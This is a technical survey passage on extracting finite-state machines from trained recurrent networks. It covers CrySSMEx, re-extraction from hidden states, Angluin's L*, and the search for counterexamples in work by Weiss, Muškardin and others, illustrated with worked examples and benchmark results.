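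C therefore contains two kinds of hidden state, depending on whether the network has been there for an odd or an even number of steps. If the two kinds lie in different parts of C, the quantizer can separate them into two macrostates, C-odd and C-even. Testing from the model vector alone would not have revealed the two kinds, because it would have produced only one result, A or B.

On the symbol a, every starting state stays in the old C. Relabelling the stored vectors shows that the hidden state alternates between C-odd and C-even. The eleven steps in the log fit this pattern, with six from odd to even and five from even to odd.

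The network had never received the symbol c in state C before. On c, all twelve recorded members and 178 of the noisy copies go to B. B's output is 1, but the correct output here is 0, so the tests have found a mistake in the network. The tester knows the correct output because the log contains the string that led to each recorded member, and the task defines a correct output for that string with c added. A noisy copy has no string of its own, so its output can only be judged against that of the member it came from.

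The new entry for c is B, because a faithful machine has to reproduce the network's mistakes. The machine changes as follows:

| Macrostate | Next on a | Next on b | Next on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (before) | C | A | None |
| C-odd (after) | C-even | B | B |
| C-even (after) | C-odd | A | B |

The log's only step into C led to member 1, so that transition now goes to C-odd. If the network enters C this way and b comes next, the old machine predicts A and the new one correctly predicts B.

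If the ten noisy copies that did not go to B on c come from both odd and even members, the new split does not explain them, and the tester can repeat these tests with half the noise. If the ten copies now go to B, the original noise probably carried them across a boundary in the network's behaviour, and the entry can stand. If they still go elsewhere, the boundary is closer to the recorded members, and C may need another split. In either case, the table should not give B a probability of 95%, because that figure depends on the amount of noise.

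Three of the ten landed too far from every model vector to have a label. The tester could make a new macrostate for them, but only noise has led there so far, and the new macrostate would add three untested transitions. Jacobsson warned that each repair would probably make the machine larger and leave it with more dead transitions, so a tester would soon have to decide which gaps to ignore.

The 190 starting states that went to B should be checked once more. Feeding every result another symbol takes 1,800 more steps and shows whether the hidden states that arrived from C behave like B's recorded members. If they do not, the entry for c should lead to a new macrostate instead of B, and here the evidence for a new macrostate would include recorded members as well as noise.

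### What the network has to allow

An extractor that works from a log does not need the network once the data is recorded, which Jacobsson counted among CrySSMEx's advantages. Re-extraction loses this advantage because the tester needs a working copy of the network and must be able to both read and set its hidden state. It therefore cannot be used on a network available only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

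Jacobsson listed conditions that existing extraction methods assumed. The network has to run in separate time steps, preferably on a limited set of symbols, and its inputs, hidden state and outputs must be clearly distinct. The hidden state must be fully observable, and methods that search from chosen hidden states must also be able to set it. The weights have to stay fixed, and the updates must be deterministic. He cautioned that he might have missed other conditions.

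Each condition matters for the tests of C. If the tester can't set part of the hidden state, that part keeps a trace of the network's last input, and the results will depend on the order of the tests. If training continues, later tests run on a different network from earlier ones. If the updates are random, an even split between A and B on b might be due to chance, so it would not show that C contains two kinds of hidden state. Some networks update randomly only during training, for example through dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. The tester has to turn such features off.

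Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke thought this degree of control was a reason to expect more of neural network research. In a position paper in *Proceedings of IJCAI International Workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning NeSy 2005* (d'Avila Garcez, Elman and Hitzler, 2005), they compared network researchers with astronomers, who have only scarce and indirect data. They argued that network researchers should not accept the same limits on precision, because they can copy a network exactly and as often as necessary. Jacobsson's thesis adds a comparison with biology. No experimenter can put two living cells into exactly the same state, but a tester can give two copies of a network identical hidden states and different inputs, so that any difference in the outcome is due to the input.

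What the tester has to set depends on the design of the network. An Elman network carries a single vector from step to step, as does the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two. Its cell vector s stores information over long periods, and its output vector v passes part of that information on:

s(t+1) = f × s(t) + i × g
v(t+1) = o × tanh(s(t+1))

The multiplications are component by component. The network computes f, i, o and g from v(t) and the next input. The gates f, i and o have values between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. Both s and v affect the next step, so both belong to the hidden state. Software often calls v alone the "hidden state", but a tester who sets only v leaves s, the long-term memory, in place from the previous run.

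The two vectors of an LSTM are also linked. Because o lies between 0 and 1, each component of v has the same sign as the matching component of s and is smaller in magnitude than its tanh. Independent noise on s and v can break this link and create a combination the network could never produce. It is safer to add noise to s, keep the recorded o and recalculate v from the second equation. The components of v also stay between −1 and 1, while those of s can grow much larger, so noise of equal strength may swamp v and barely change s.

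In a network with stacked recurrent layers, the tester has to load the joined vector of all layers' hidden states that Weiss and colleagues use, with every part taken from the same moment. Setting the lower layer to a hidden state from C while the upper layer still holds one from A would test a mixture of the two. The tester doesn't have to set layers without memory, because the network recalculates them at every step. The network that Jacobsson and colleagues analysed had one such layer, with ten ordinary units, after its 1,000 recurrent units.

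State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, update their memory with linear equations. They usually have many layers, and each layer keeps several numbers per channel. A model with 24 layers, 1,536 channels per layer and 16 numbers per channel carries 589,824 numbers from one step to the next. Some designs, such as Mamba, also pass each layer's input through a short filter that covers the last few steps. The recent values in that filter affect the next output, so the tester has to save and load them too. To train faster, these models often process a whole sequence at once, starting from an empty memory. For re-extraction, they have to run one step at a time from the loaded memory.

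With any of these designs, the tester can easily overlook part of the hidden state, but replaying the log will usually reveal the omission. The tester loads a recorded hidden state, feeds the network the symbols that followed it in the log, and compares the new hidden states and outputs with the recorded ones. They should match, apart from tiny rounding differences. For C, the tester could load member 1, feed the network the symbol a eleven times and then b, and check that it passes through the other eleven members and ends at the recorded hidden state in A.

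## Using the extracted machine to choose the next test

In the example of C, the tester found the weak entries by reading the table. A larger machine can have thousands of entries, and each repair changes which are weak, so a program needs a rule for choosing the next test. Jacobsson built on earlier work with networks that have no memory.

### Queries to a network without memory

Several early rule extractors searched through possible if-then rules and checked each one against the network. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 3ⁿ rules of the simplest kind, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem. A learning program usually has a fixed set of examples, but a trained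 network can quickly classify any input, so the program can create new examples wherever it lacks them. Their method was more efficient than conventional search.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried networks to build decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions about it. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data near the bottom of the tree, because each question divides the examples among its branches. Their program, TREPAN, makes up the shortage by generating random inputs at each branch that fit the answers so far and having the network classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

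TREPAN stops dividing a branch once it is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. If every example agrees, that takes 59 of them, by the formula used earlier for C on a. C on b has one. To decide which branch to work on next, TREPAN gives each a score:

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. The branch with the most disagreements overall therefore gets the highest score.

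On four datasets, TREPAN's trees, with at most 15 questions each, agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. For heart disease, the trees were 81.8% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 71.0% for trees that a standard program, C4.5, built from the training data. Queries may not explain the whole gain over C4.5, because TREPAN also relabeled the training examples with the network's classifications.

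With a recurrent network, the tester has to set a hidden state before each query and then use the quantizer to assign the resulting hidden state to a macrostate, which the quantizer may do incorrectly. Mistakes also spread further than in a decision tree, where a wrong leaf affects only the inputs that reach it. A wrong transition can make every later prediction for the same string wrong.

### How CrySSMEx refines its machine

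CrySSMEx is short for Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor. "Substochastic" refers to the way its probabilities can sum to less than 1 after a dead transition. The algorithm needs a log and a rule that sorts the network's outputs into a finite set of symbols. It then works as follows:

1. Put all the hidden states in the log into one macrostate and build a machine with a single state.
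2. In each macrostate with a nonzero entropy, find the input symbol with the most uncertain output. If all the outputs are certain, find the symbol with the most uncertain next macrostate.
3. Collect the logged hidden states at which that symbol arrived, and label each with the output or next macrostate that followed.
4. Split the macrostate by giving each label a model vector, the average of the hidden states with that label. If this does not separate the labels completely, split the pieces again, then join the pieces that share a label.
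5. Rebuild the machine from the whole log. Merge macrostates that the log gives no reason to keep apart, and rebuild it again.
6. Stop if every entropy is zero. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The repeated splits produce a tree of quantizers. To classify a hidden state, the program finds the nearest model vector at the top of the tree, follows that branch to the next set of model vectors, and continues until it reaches a macrostate. Unlike a grid with equal intervals, the tree can divide one part of the space finely and leave another whole. The user does not have to choose the number of macrostates, and the same log always gives the same machine.

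Jacobsson illustrates the algorithm with a network trained on the language made from ba, dii and guuu. The network cannot predict which consonant will start the next syllable, so the extractor treats all consonant predictions as one output symbol. In the single-state machine, the network predicts another i after half of the i's and a consonant after the other half, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. After u, the split is two to one, which gives 0.92 bits, and after the other letters the entropy is zero. The algorithm therefore begins with i, separating the hidden states in which the network received the first i of a syllable from those in which it received the second.

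Another round of splitting and merging leaves two macrostates that determine every output. But on the letter u, one of them leads sometimes to itself and sometimes to the other. The third round splits that macrostate, and the resulting machine has three macrostates and no uncertainty.

Merging is less straightforward because two macrostates can each be compatible with a third but not with each other. Suppose the network outputs 0 when c arrives in macrostate P and 1 when it arrives in R, but the log has no case of c arriving in Q. If nothing else distinguishes the three, Q is compatible with both P and R, which are incompatible with each other. The thesis version merges macrostates only if they are compatible with exactly the same others, so it keeps all three apart. The 2007 version by Jacobsson and colleagues would merge all three, even though P and R give different outputs for c.

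### How far the algorithm reached

Jacobsson tried CrySSMEx on four kinds of system:

| System | Log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 hidden units, trained on ba, dii and guuu | 100,000 syllables | 3 macrostates after 3 rounds |
| 100 networks with 2 hidden units each, trained on runs of n 0s followed by n 1s | 200 strings for each n from 1 to 10 | 11 macrostates for every network, after 9 or 10 rounds |
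| Untrained network with 1,000 hidden units | 10,000 random inputs | 19 macrostates after 6 rounds |
| Chaotic equation with one variable | 100,000 steps | No deterministic machine |

On the language of 0s and 1s, a quantizer with equal intervals typically needed at least 40 intervals per hidden unit before its machine behaved like the network, and it produced 25 to 70 macrostates. CrySSMEx needed only 11 macrostates. It extracted 90 machines of one type and 10 of another, but all of them gave the same outputs as the networks on the log. Jacobsson left open why there were two types.

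The network with 1,000 hidden units had more than a million weights, and its log took up over 230 megabytes. The extracted machine was small because the weights were random and very small, so earlier inputs soon stopped affecting the network's state. With larger weights, the machine sometimes seemed to grow without limit. The number of hidden units therefore matters less than how complicated the network's behaviour is.

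The chaotic equation makes the same point with a single variable:

s(t+1) = r × s(t) × (1 − s(t))

The output records whether s rose, fell or stayed the same. At r = 3.5, s repeats a cycle of four values and the output alternates between rise and fall, so two macrostates are enough. At settings where s is chaotic, the machine generally predicted more steps before its first mistake after further rounds, but the number of macrostates grew exponentially.

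Small logs caused a different failure. When Jacobsson used only ten strings of each length for the language of 0s and 1s, the algorithm sometimes got stuck in a loop, with merges undoing earlier splits. Skipping those merges let it finish, but with more macrostates than necessary. Re-extraction may run into the same problems, since rare macrostates have little data.

### Why it stops too early

CrySSMEx stops when its machine explains the log perfectly, even if the network can do things that the log does not contain. In the experiment with 0s and 1s, the log ended at n = 10. When Jacobsson added longer strings, some networks made mistakes on them, and one machine reproduced a network's error of predicting the next 0 too early at n = 11. Running the algorithm longer on the original log could not have revealed that error.

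The invented log has the same problem. CrySSMEx will split A because of the conflict on b, but it won't split C, because all three of C's entropies are zero. Once it has removed the uncertainty elsewhere, it stops with C's misleading entry for b and the gap for c still in place, and running it again would produce the same machine.

The 2007 paper describes CrySSMEx as improving the weakest point of its current machine through "active data selection". It selects only from hidden states already in the log. Jacobsson argues in his thesis that the same principle could guide the collection of new data.

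### The Empirical Machine

As future work, Jacobsson's thesis proposes an Empirical Machine, a system that uses the extracted machine to choose the next test. The thesis does not implement it. An extractor, such as CrySSMEx, would first build the best machine it can from the current log. A program would then run the network in situations where that machine is based on little or no evidence, add the results to the log and restart the extractor. The cycle could continue indefinitely, and a user could direct it towards questions of interest. Users would no longer need to supply a log, only the network and a way of interpreting its outputs.

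If the machine stores counts of visits and transitions, the program can find where it lacks evidence. Jacobsson imagined a query language that would let a user request the 20 least-used transitions, or an input sequence that should make all the macrostates about equally common. His examples also include a command to remove every macrostate with ten visits or fewer. This would simplify the machine but work against re-extraction. The command would keep C, which has 12 visits, but after the split it would delete both C-odd and C-even, which would have six each.

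### Comparing strategies on A, B and C

One strategy Jacobsson suggests for gathering the new data is to choose inputs that the current machine predicts will even out the visits to each macrostate. In the invented log, A and B have 9,988 visits between them, an average of 4,994, so C needs about 4,980 more. The machine predicts that the input a always keeps the network in C, so the easiest plan is to bring the network into C once and then feed it a's almost five thousand times. If the prediction holds, this evens out the visits but adds no evidence about the inputs b and c.

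Replaying the string that originally led to C would not help either, because the network is deterministic and would pass through the same twelve hidden states every time. It is better to increase the number of different hidden states tested with each symbol.

Forcing the network along dead transitions resolves C on c, because one step from any recorded member of C shows that c leads to B. But C on b has one observation, so it is not a dead transition. This strategy would leave its entry as A, which is wrong for half of the recorded members of C.

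The program must run these tests interactively, because the best next input depends on where c leads, which the machine cannot show. If c leads to B, the program might next try a symbol with little evidence in B, but a different symbol may be more useful if c leads to A. By checking the macrostate after every step, the program can also detect immediately when the network has left the predicted route.

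A third strategy is to choose inputs on which the machine will probably fail to predict the network. Jacobsson considered this reasonable, and notes that he and a colleague, Olsson, had used a similar idea in 2000 to find problematic inputs for feedforward networks. The machine's stored probabilities are a poor guide here, because they give C on b no chance of failure. Adding one imaginary case of each result, as in the earlier entropy table, gives more useful estimates. If the machine always predicts the most common result, its chance of failure is one minus that result's share:

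| Macrostate and symbol | Times observed | Estimated chance of failure | Expected failures per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on c | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| C on b | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| A on b | 100 | 41% | 41 |
| C on a | 11 | 14% | 1.6 |

The last column multiplies the chance of failure by the number of observations, much as TREPAN multiplies reach by the rate of disagreement. Ranking by chance of failure puts C on c first and C on b second, which suits a search for rare behaviour. Ranking by expected number of failures puts A on b far ahead and C on c last. This second order is better for improving fidelity on typical inputs, but a tester who followed it would never test a transition that the log lacks, even if a mistake there would be serious. But ignoring frequency can fill the machine with rules that are irrelevant in use, as Jacobsson acknowledges.

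A on b ranks fairly high in both columns, but it needs a split rather than more data. The program should therefore let CrySSMEx finish with the existing log before choosing new tests, so that it doesn't run tests to resolve uncertainty that a better quantizer would remove.

A test can also cause CrySSMEx to split a state. The log's only observation of C on b started from member 12 and led to A. If the program tests b from member 1, the network goes to B. With two different results, the entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit and CrySSMEx splits C. But it has only two labelled hidden states, so it puts the border halfway between them, and some of the other members may fall on the wrong side. The recorded steps on a could then seem inconsistent, which would cause unnecessary splits. Testing b from the other ten members takes only ten more steps and gives the algorithm six examples of each result.

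The program should keep the old data when it logs new tests, as Jacobsson advises. If a new log containing only tests of b and c replaced the old one, the machine would lose its transition from C on a. The next round would have to test a again, and if that log also replaced the previous one, the transitions on b and c would disappear. However, the program should count only the records from ordinary use when it calculates the expected number of failures.

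## Reaching states through input strings alone

The tests described so far begin with a hidden state that the tester writes into the network. The main alternative is to start the network in its normal starting state for every test and use an ordinary input string, called an access string, to bring it to the state of interest. If w is the access string for member 1 of macrostate C in the invented log, the tester can fill the gap for c by running the network on w followed by c.

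Running a recorded member's access string gives the same result as loading its hidden state. But a noisy copy of a member has no known access string, so string tests cannot start from it. String tests visit only reachable hidden states, and every mistake they find comes with an input that reproduces it. The tester does not need to set the hidden state, and some of the methods below do not read it either.

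The difficulty is to find access strings for situations that nobody has recorded.

### Angluin's L*

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of query. The answer to a membership query is the correct output for a given string. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine, and the answer is either confirmation that the machine is correct or a counterexample, a string on which it is wrong. When L* is applied to a network, running the network on a string answers a membership query.

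One example is a network that reads 0s and 1s and outputs 1 until it has received two 1s in a row, then outputs 0 for the rest of the string. L* keeps a table with a row for each access string and each access string extended by one symbol, and a column for each suffix to add to those strings. At first, the only access string and the only suffix are the empty string. The network outputs 1 for the empty string, for 0 and for 1, so L* assigns them to the same state and proposes a one-state machine that always outputs 1.

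This machine is wrong about 11, so suppose the equivalence query returns that string. It shows that the empty string and the string 1 lead to different states. If the network receives another 1, its output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The suffix 1 therefore distinguishes the two states, and L* gives it a column:

| String | Output | Output after a further 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
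| Empty | 1 | 1 | Start |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Start |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | One |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Start |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | Stopped |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | Stopped |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | Stopped |

The row for 1 now matches no earlier row, so 1 becomes the access string of a new state, and L* adds its extensions, 10 and 11. The row for 11 is also new, but its extensions have the same row, so the table is complete. The extensions also give the transitions. For example, 10 has the same outputs as the empty string, so state One returns to Start on 0. L* used eleven membership queries to build this three-state machine.

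L* needs no quantizer because it groups strings by the outputs that follow them, not by the positions of their hidden states. It treats two strings as equivalent until it finds a suffix that leads to different outputs when added to each. If a finite-state machine can describe the network exactly and every equivalence query gets a correct answer, L* returns the smallest such machine. The work grows polynomially with the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025) describes a software library that still alternates between L*'s two phases, exploring the system and checking the resulting machine.

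No general procedure can answer the equivalence query exactly for a recurrent network. Practical methods look for a counterexample and accept the machine if they fail to find one. A rare behaviour is missing from the machine if this search stops too early. The methods below differ mainly in how they search.

### Random tests and what they miss

The simplest search runs the machine and the network on random strings. In 2018 Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine used this approach to extract machines from neural networks, with a number of tests that gives a statistical guarantee. For the i-th equivalence query, the number is

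(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

Here ε is the share of strings on which the user will tolerate disagreement, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. If the machine disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of strings, the chance that m independent tests all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The formula chooses m so that this chance is at most δ/2^i for the i-th query. This limit halves with each query, so later queries need more tests, but the total risk stays at or below δ over any number of queries.

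With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes about 3,690 tests, the second about 4,380 and the tenth about 9,930. If the machine and the network agree on every test in a query, the extractor accepts the machine, with at least 95% confidence that the two disagree on no more than one string in a thousand.

The guarantee holds even if the tests miss a lot of rare behaviour. A set of 3,690 tests has a 69% chance of missing a disagreement that affects one string in 10,000, and a 99.6% chance of missing one that affects one string in a million.

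The guarantee also applies only to strings from the same source as the tests. Suppose the network in the L* example has a fault. If it receives fifteen 0s in a row after it has stopped, it outputs 1 again for the rest of the string. About one in 28,000 random strings of twenty symbols triggers the fault. The three-state machine would have an 88% chance of passing the first equivalence query, and its error rate on such strings would be far below the limit. But if a 1 stands for an alarm and a 0 for a quiet minute, long runs of 0s are normal, and the fault could occur every day.

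### Using hidden states to find disagreements

Weiss and colleagues (2018) used hidden states to direct the search. Their extractor keeps two descriptions of the network, the current L* machine and a machine built with a quantizer and a breadth-first search. If the two classify a string differently, at least one is wrong, and running the network on that string shows which.

The extractor explores both machines in parallel. For each macrostate it reaches, it records which state of the L* machine the same string leads to. If the network's output for a string differs from that of the L* machine, the string is a counterexample. The machines also conflict when two strings lead to the same macrostate but to different states of the L* machine. Some suffix must distinguish those two states, so the extractor appends it to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the L* machine gives the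 wrong output for either extended string, that string is a counterexample. If both of its outputs are right, the network treats the two original strings differently, so the extractor splits the macrostate and restarts the comparison.

For example, suppose the quantizer for the network that stops after 11 begins with a single macrostate, and L* has already found the three states of its machine. The empty string and the string 1 lead to the same macrostate but to different states, Start and One, in the L* machine. The suffix 1 distinguishes Start from One, so the extractor runs the network on 1 and 11 and gets outputs of 1 and 0. The outputs differ, so the L* machine is right and the quantizer has to separate the two hidden states.

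The extractor therefore uses the hidden states only to decide where to look for counterexamples. It confirms each one by running a complete string, so a poor quantizer can waste time or hide a disagreement but cannot create a false one. Every state in the final machine can also be reached by a real input string. Re-extraction doesn't guarantee this when its starting states come from noise.

A coarse quantizer can hide disagreements at the start. When L* proposes its one-state machine for the example, a search that uses a quantizer with one macrostate stops before it reaches 11 and finds no disagreement. Weiss and colleagues guarded against this by supplying one accepted and one rejected string, and by making the first split much finer than later ones. The first split cuts the space along ten dimensions into up to 1,024 regions, while each later split adds only one. In a longer version of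 the study, published in 2022, they removed the fine first split and the extra test strings that they had used on randomly generated languages. The extractor then accepted most of the first machines that L* proposed, and average agreement with the networks fell from 88–100% to 54–75%.

### Parentheses and email addresses

The best-known experiment used strings of lower-case letters and parentheses, which the network had to accept if every parenthesis had a partner. No finite-state machine can recognise this language completely, because it would have to count to any depth. It can only be correct up to a fixed depth of nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on about 44,700 strings with up to eleven levels of nesting. Both networks classified all of their training strings correctly. L* then had 400 seconds to extract a machine from each, with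 counterexamples either from the hidden-state method or from random strings:

| Network and search | Greatest nesting depth | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU, random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM, hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM, random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

L* typically learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. The hidden-state search found each one within 14 seconds, and most were as short as possible, such as ((())). The random search tried up to 1,000 strings of each length. For the LSTM, it took 231.5 seconds to find its last counterexample, a 24-symbol string with three levels of nesting.

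It was so slow because random strings rarely have deep, balanced nesting. If each of the 28 symbols is equally likely, a random string of ten symbols has about one chance in three million of being balanced with at least three levels, and a string of 24 symbols has only about one in 13,000. An extractor with ε = 0.001 could therefore accept a machine that handles only two levels.

The agreement figures depend on which strings were in the training set. A machine that stops at eight levels rejects every balanced string with nine or more levels. Since the LSTM's machine disagreed with the network on only 0.02% of the training strings, or about nine of them, the set must have contained very few strings that deep. The high agreement therefore does not show how well the machine describes the network at nine to eleven levels.

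The search also found mistakes in the networks. Near the end of the extraction, it returned an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. In another experiment, an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample other than the one supplied at the start.

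A third network learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test accuracy. After 9.5 seconds L* proposed the intended machine, and an extractor judged by accuracy would have stopped there. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which lacks four of the five digits. The final machine had 118 states and agreed with the network on all its training strings.

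### Where the method slows down

Finding a fault did not always lead to a good machine. For the email network, L* produced a machine with 134 states after 178 seconds, but it agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. L* ran out of time in the next round. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small machine could describe what the network had learned. L* does not allow for noise, so it adds states for every irregularity, and each new state adds more rows to fill in its table.

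The 2022 version reports a test of whether a longer time limit improved extraction from networks that had imperfectly learned languages with ten symbols that needed ten states. When the limit rose from 50 to 1,000 seconds, the average machine grew from 113–141 states to 728–830, but agreement with the network improved by only three to six percentage points. Filling the table took most of the time, since equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

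In the same runs, the machines that L* built from strings agreed with their networks on 81% to 90% of strings at 1,000 seconds, while those built from the quantizer's grouping of hidden states agreed on only 61% to 70%. The comparison is biased towards L*, because the extractor refined the quantizer only when L* could not account for a conflict. Still, the results suggest that a quantizer can be good enough to find counterexamples but too crude to supply the final machine.

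Long counterexamples can also slow L* down. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of bracket. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave every symbol in it a high enough probability. Sampling from the network's predictions produced a 57-symbol counterexample in less than a second, but L* was still processing it at the 400-second time limit. With samples limited to ten symbols, L* produced 23 machines in the same time. This matters for rare states because some may have only long access strings.

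L* also takes many queries when the alphabet is large, because its table has a row for every access string extended by every symbol. For the news-title network, with its 20,317 words, a machine with 40 states and ten suffixes would require about eight million membership queries before any search for counterexamples. The experiments above used at most 38 symbols.

Agreement between the two machines also does not prove that either one matches the network, because both can miss the same behaviour. Weiss and colleagues left a guarantee of equivalence to future work.

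### Tests guided by the learned machine

Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept L* but changed the search. They borrowed from conformance testing, which checks whether a program behaves like its specification. Their tests use the machine that L* has learned so far and need only outputs from the network.

In the main version, the random W-method, each test string consists of the access string of a state in the current machine, then some random symbols, then a suffix that helps identify the state reached. The tester can give every state the same number of tests, however rarely the network enters it in use. In the invented log, C accounted for 12 steps in 10,000, but it could get as many tests as A. Re-extraction has a similar aim, but it sets the state directly instead of using access strings.

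Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, gives the detailed results. The first experiment used the Tomita languages, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that researchers have long used as benchmarks. A machine with at most five states can recognise any of them. Each network had two layers of 50 units and made no errors on its training and validation strings. The extractors had 500 seconds per network, and produced machines with these numbers of states:

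| Strings the network should accept | Method of Weiss and colleagues | Random tests with a guarantee | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| No odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| No 000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| Numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of three | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
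| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, with any block optional | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Where a machine has more than five states, the network does not follow the intended rule exactly. Guided tests exposed such faults in six of the seven networks. The method of Weiss and colleagues clearly exposed them only for the sixth language. For most of the others, it returned the machine for the intended language, which was correct for the task but did not match the network's actual behavior.

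Muškardin treats the larger machine as the more accurate one because each counterexample adds states and L* never adds a state without evidence. The number of states is a reasonable count of the distinctions each search found, but a weaker measure of fidelity, since the email network's 134-state machine was also based on real strings and performed almost at chance. A machine with 3,945 states is too large to be a readable summary of the network.

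In the third language, finding one fault helped the guided search find others. Both random and guided tests quickly produced the correct five-state machine. Guided tests then needed 1,428 strings to find the network's first fault, while random ones needed 33,929. The guided search went on to find six more counterexamples with at most 124 tests each, while the random search took more than 20,000 for each of its next two and then stopped at 46 states. Once L* has a state for the faulty behaviour, later tests can start there.

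Guided tests can miss hidden faults because of the same dependence. Until a test reveals a fault, the machine has no state for it, so the search cannot target it. In the example network that resumes after fifteen 0s, a guided test can begin with 11, but the fifteen 0s must still come up at random. With 18 random symbols after 11, the chance of this is about one in 13,000, only about twice the chance for a fully random string of the same total length.

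Knowledge of the task can improve the odds. For balanced parentheses, letters should leave the network's state unchanged, so Muškardin used a search that mostly chooses symbols that change the machine's state. The first step was to extract machines with the other two methods. Guided tests then looked for strings on which these accepted machines were wrong:

| Machine accepted by | Random W-method | Search that favours changes of state |
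|---|---|---|
| Method of Weiss and colleagues | 0.4 to 4.8 seconds per counterexample | 0.01 to 0.03 seconds |
| Random tests with a guarantee | 15 to 354 tests | 1 to 14 tests |

The second machine had passed random tests with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. At these settings, the third equivalence query, which accepted the machine, requires nearly 6,700 tests. The guarantee covers only strings from the random source, so there is no contradiction. Guided tests have no comparable guarantee, because their source changes whenever the machine does.

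In Muškardin's experiment, the program by Weiss and colleagues accepted a machine after two counterexamples, whereas in their own experiment it found ten for the GRU before time ran out. The two experiments used different networks and training strings, and Muškardin reports one representative run for each case, so the comparison needs some caution. Muškardin's result shows that the hidden-state search can stop too early, but not how often it does.

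### When small error rates hide many faults

Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) won first place in TAYSIR, a competition to extract simple models from networks trained on undisclosed tasks. Besides L*, they used an algorithm called KV, which explores depth first and needs about one equivalence query per state. This makes it easier to stop at a chosen size when no finite machine fits the network exactly. Their method reads no hidden states, so they could also apply it to transformers, which do not carry a single vector from step to step.

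A machine can have a low error rate and still miss a network's rare behaviour. For one network, a machine with 18 states disagreed with the correct labels on only 0.0002% of the organisers' hidden test strings, but a stronger search found many counterexamples and made the machine much larger. According to Muškardin, the network had learned a simple language but failed on some strings outside its usual range. For another network, a machine with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12%, and one with 7,708 states reduced this only to 0.075%. Whether the extra states are worth having depends on whether the user wants to summarise typical behaviour or catalogue exceptions.

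### Searching for violations of a property

A tester who cares about one kind of mistake can aim the search at it. Igor Khmelnitsky and colleagues published a version of this in 2021 and called it property-directed verification. The tester writes the requirement as a second finite-state machine. For the email network, the requirement might be that every accepted string contains an @ sign. That machine needs only two states, one for before the first @ and one for after it.

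The search then works as follows:

1. L* proposes a machine for the network.
2. A standard algorithm combines it with the requirement and looks for a string that the proposed machine accepts but the requirement forbids.
3. If there is such a string, the tester runs the network on it. If the network accepts it, the tester has found a real violation. If the network rejects it, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the machine.
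4. If there is no such string, the tester compares the machine with the network on random strings, and any counterexample starts another round.

For the email network, "25.net" would be a real violation. The second step takes little computation because the combined machine has at most as many states as the product of the numbers of states in the proposed machine and the requirement, which is 268 for a 134-state machine and a two-state requirement. The algorithm examines all of the combined machine's states, so it finds a forbidden string however unlikely that string is in ordinary use.

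A violation can also indicate many related faults. If the string passes through a loop in the machine, the tester can repeat the looping part and check whether the network still accepts the longer strings. This helps distinguish a systematic error from an isolated one.

However, the method thoroughly checks only the proposed machine. If the machine meets the requirement, the network may still violate it in a way L* has not yet discovered, and the fourth step returns to random tests, which have the weaknesses described above. Replacing them with guided tests would be a natural improvement. The tester also has to know what to forbid, so the method does not search for unexpected behaviour that breaks no stated rule.

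### Newer extractors

Recent work has reduced the computation needed for parts of these methods, but they still have to stop somewhere. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud follow Weiss and colleagues but simplify the quantizer. Instead of training a classifier for each split, they place a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting hidden states, at right angles to the line joining them, which takes only a few arithmetic operations.

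They tested it on 27 small languages, using networks with 16 hidden units and a ten-second limit. On all strings up to the maximum training length, the extracted machines agreed completely with 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. For 23 of the LSTMs, the final correction came sooner than with the older kind of split. One LSTM was only 83% accurate on its task, but its machine still reproduced it perfectly on these strings, so fidelity did not depend on the network being right.

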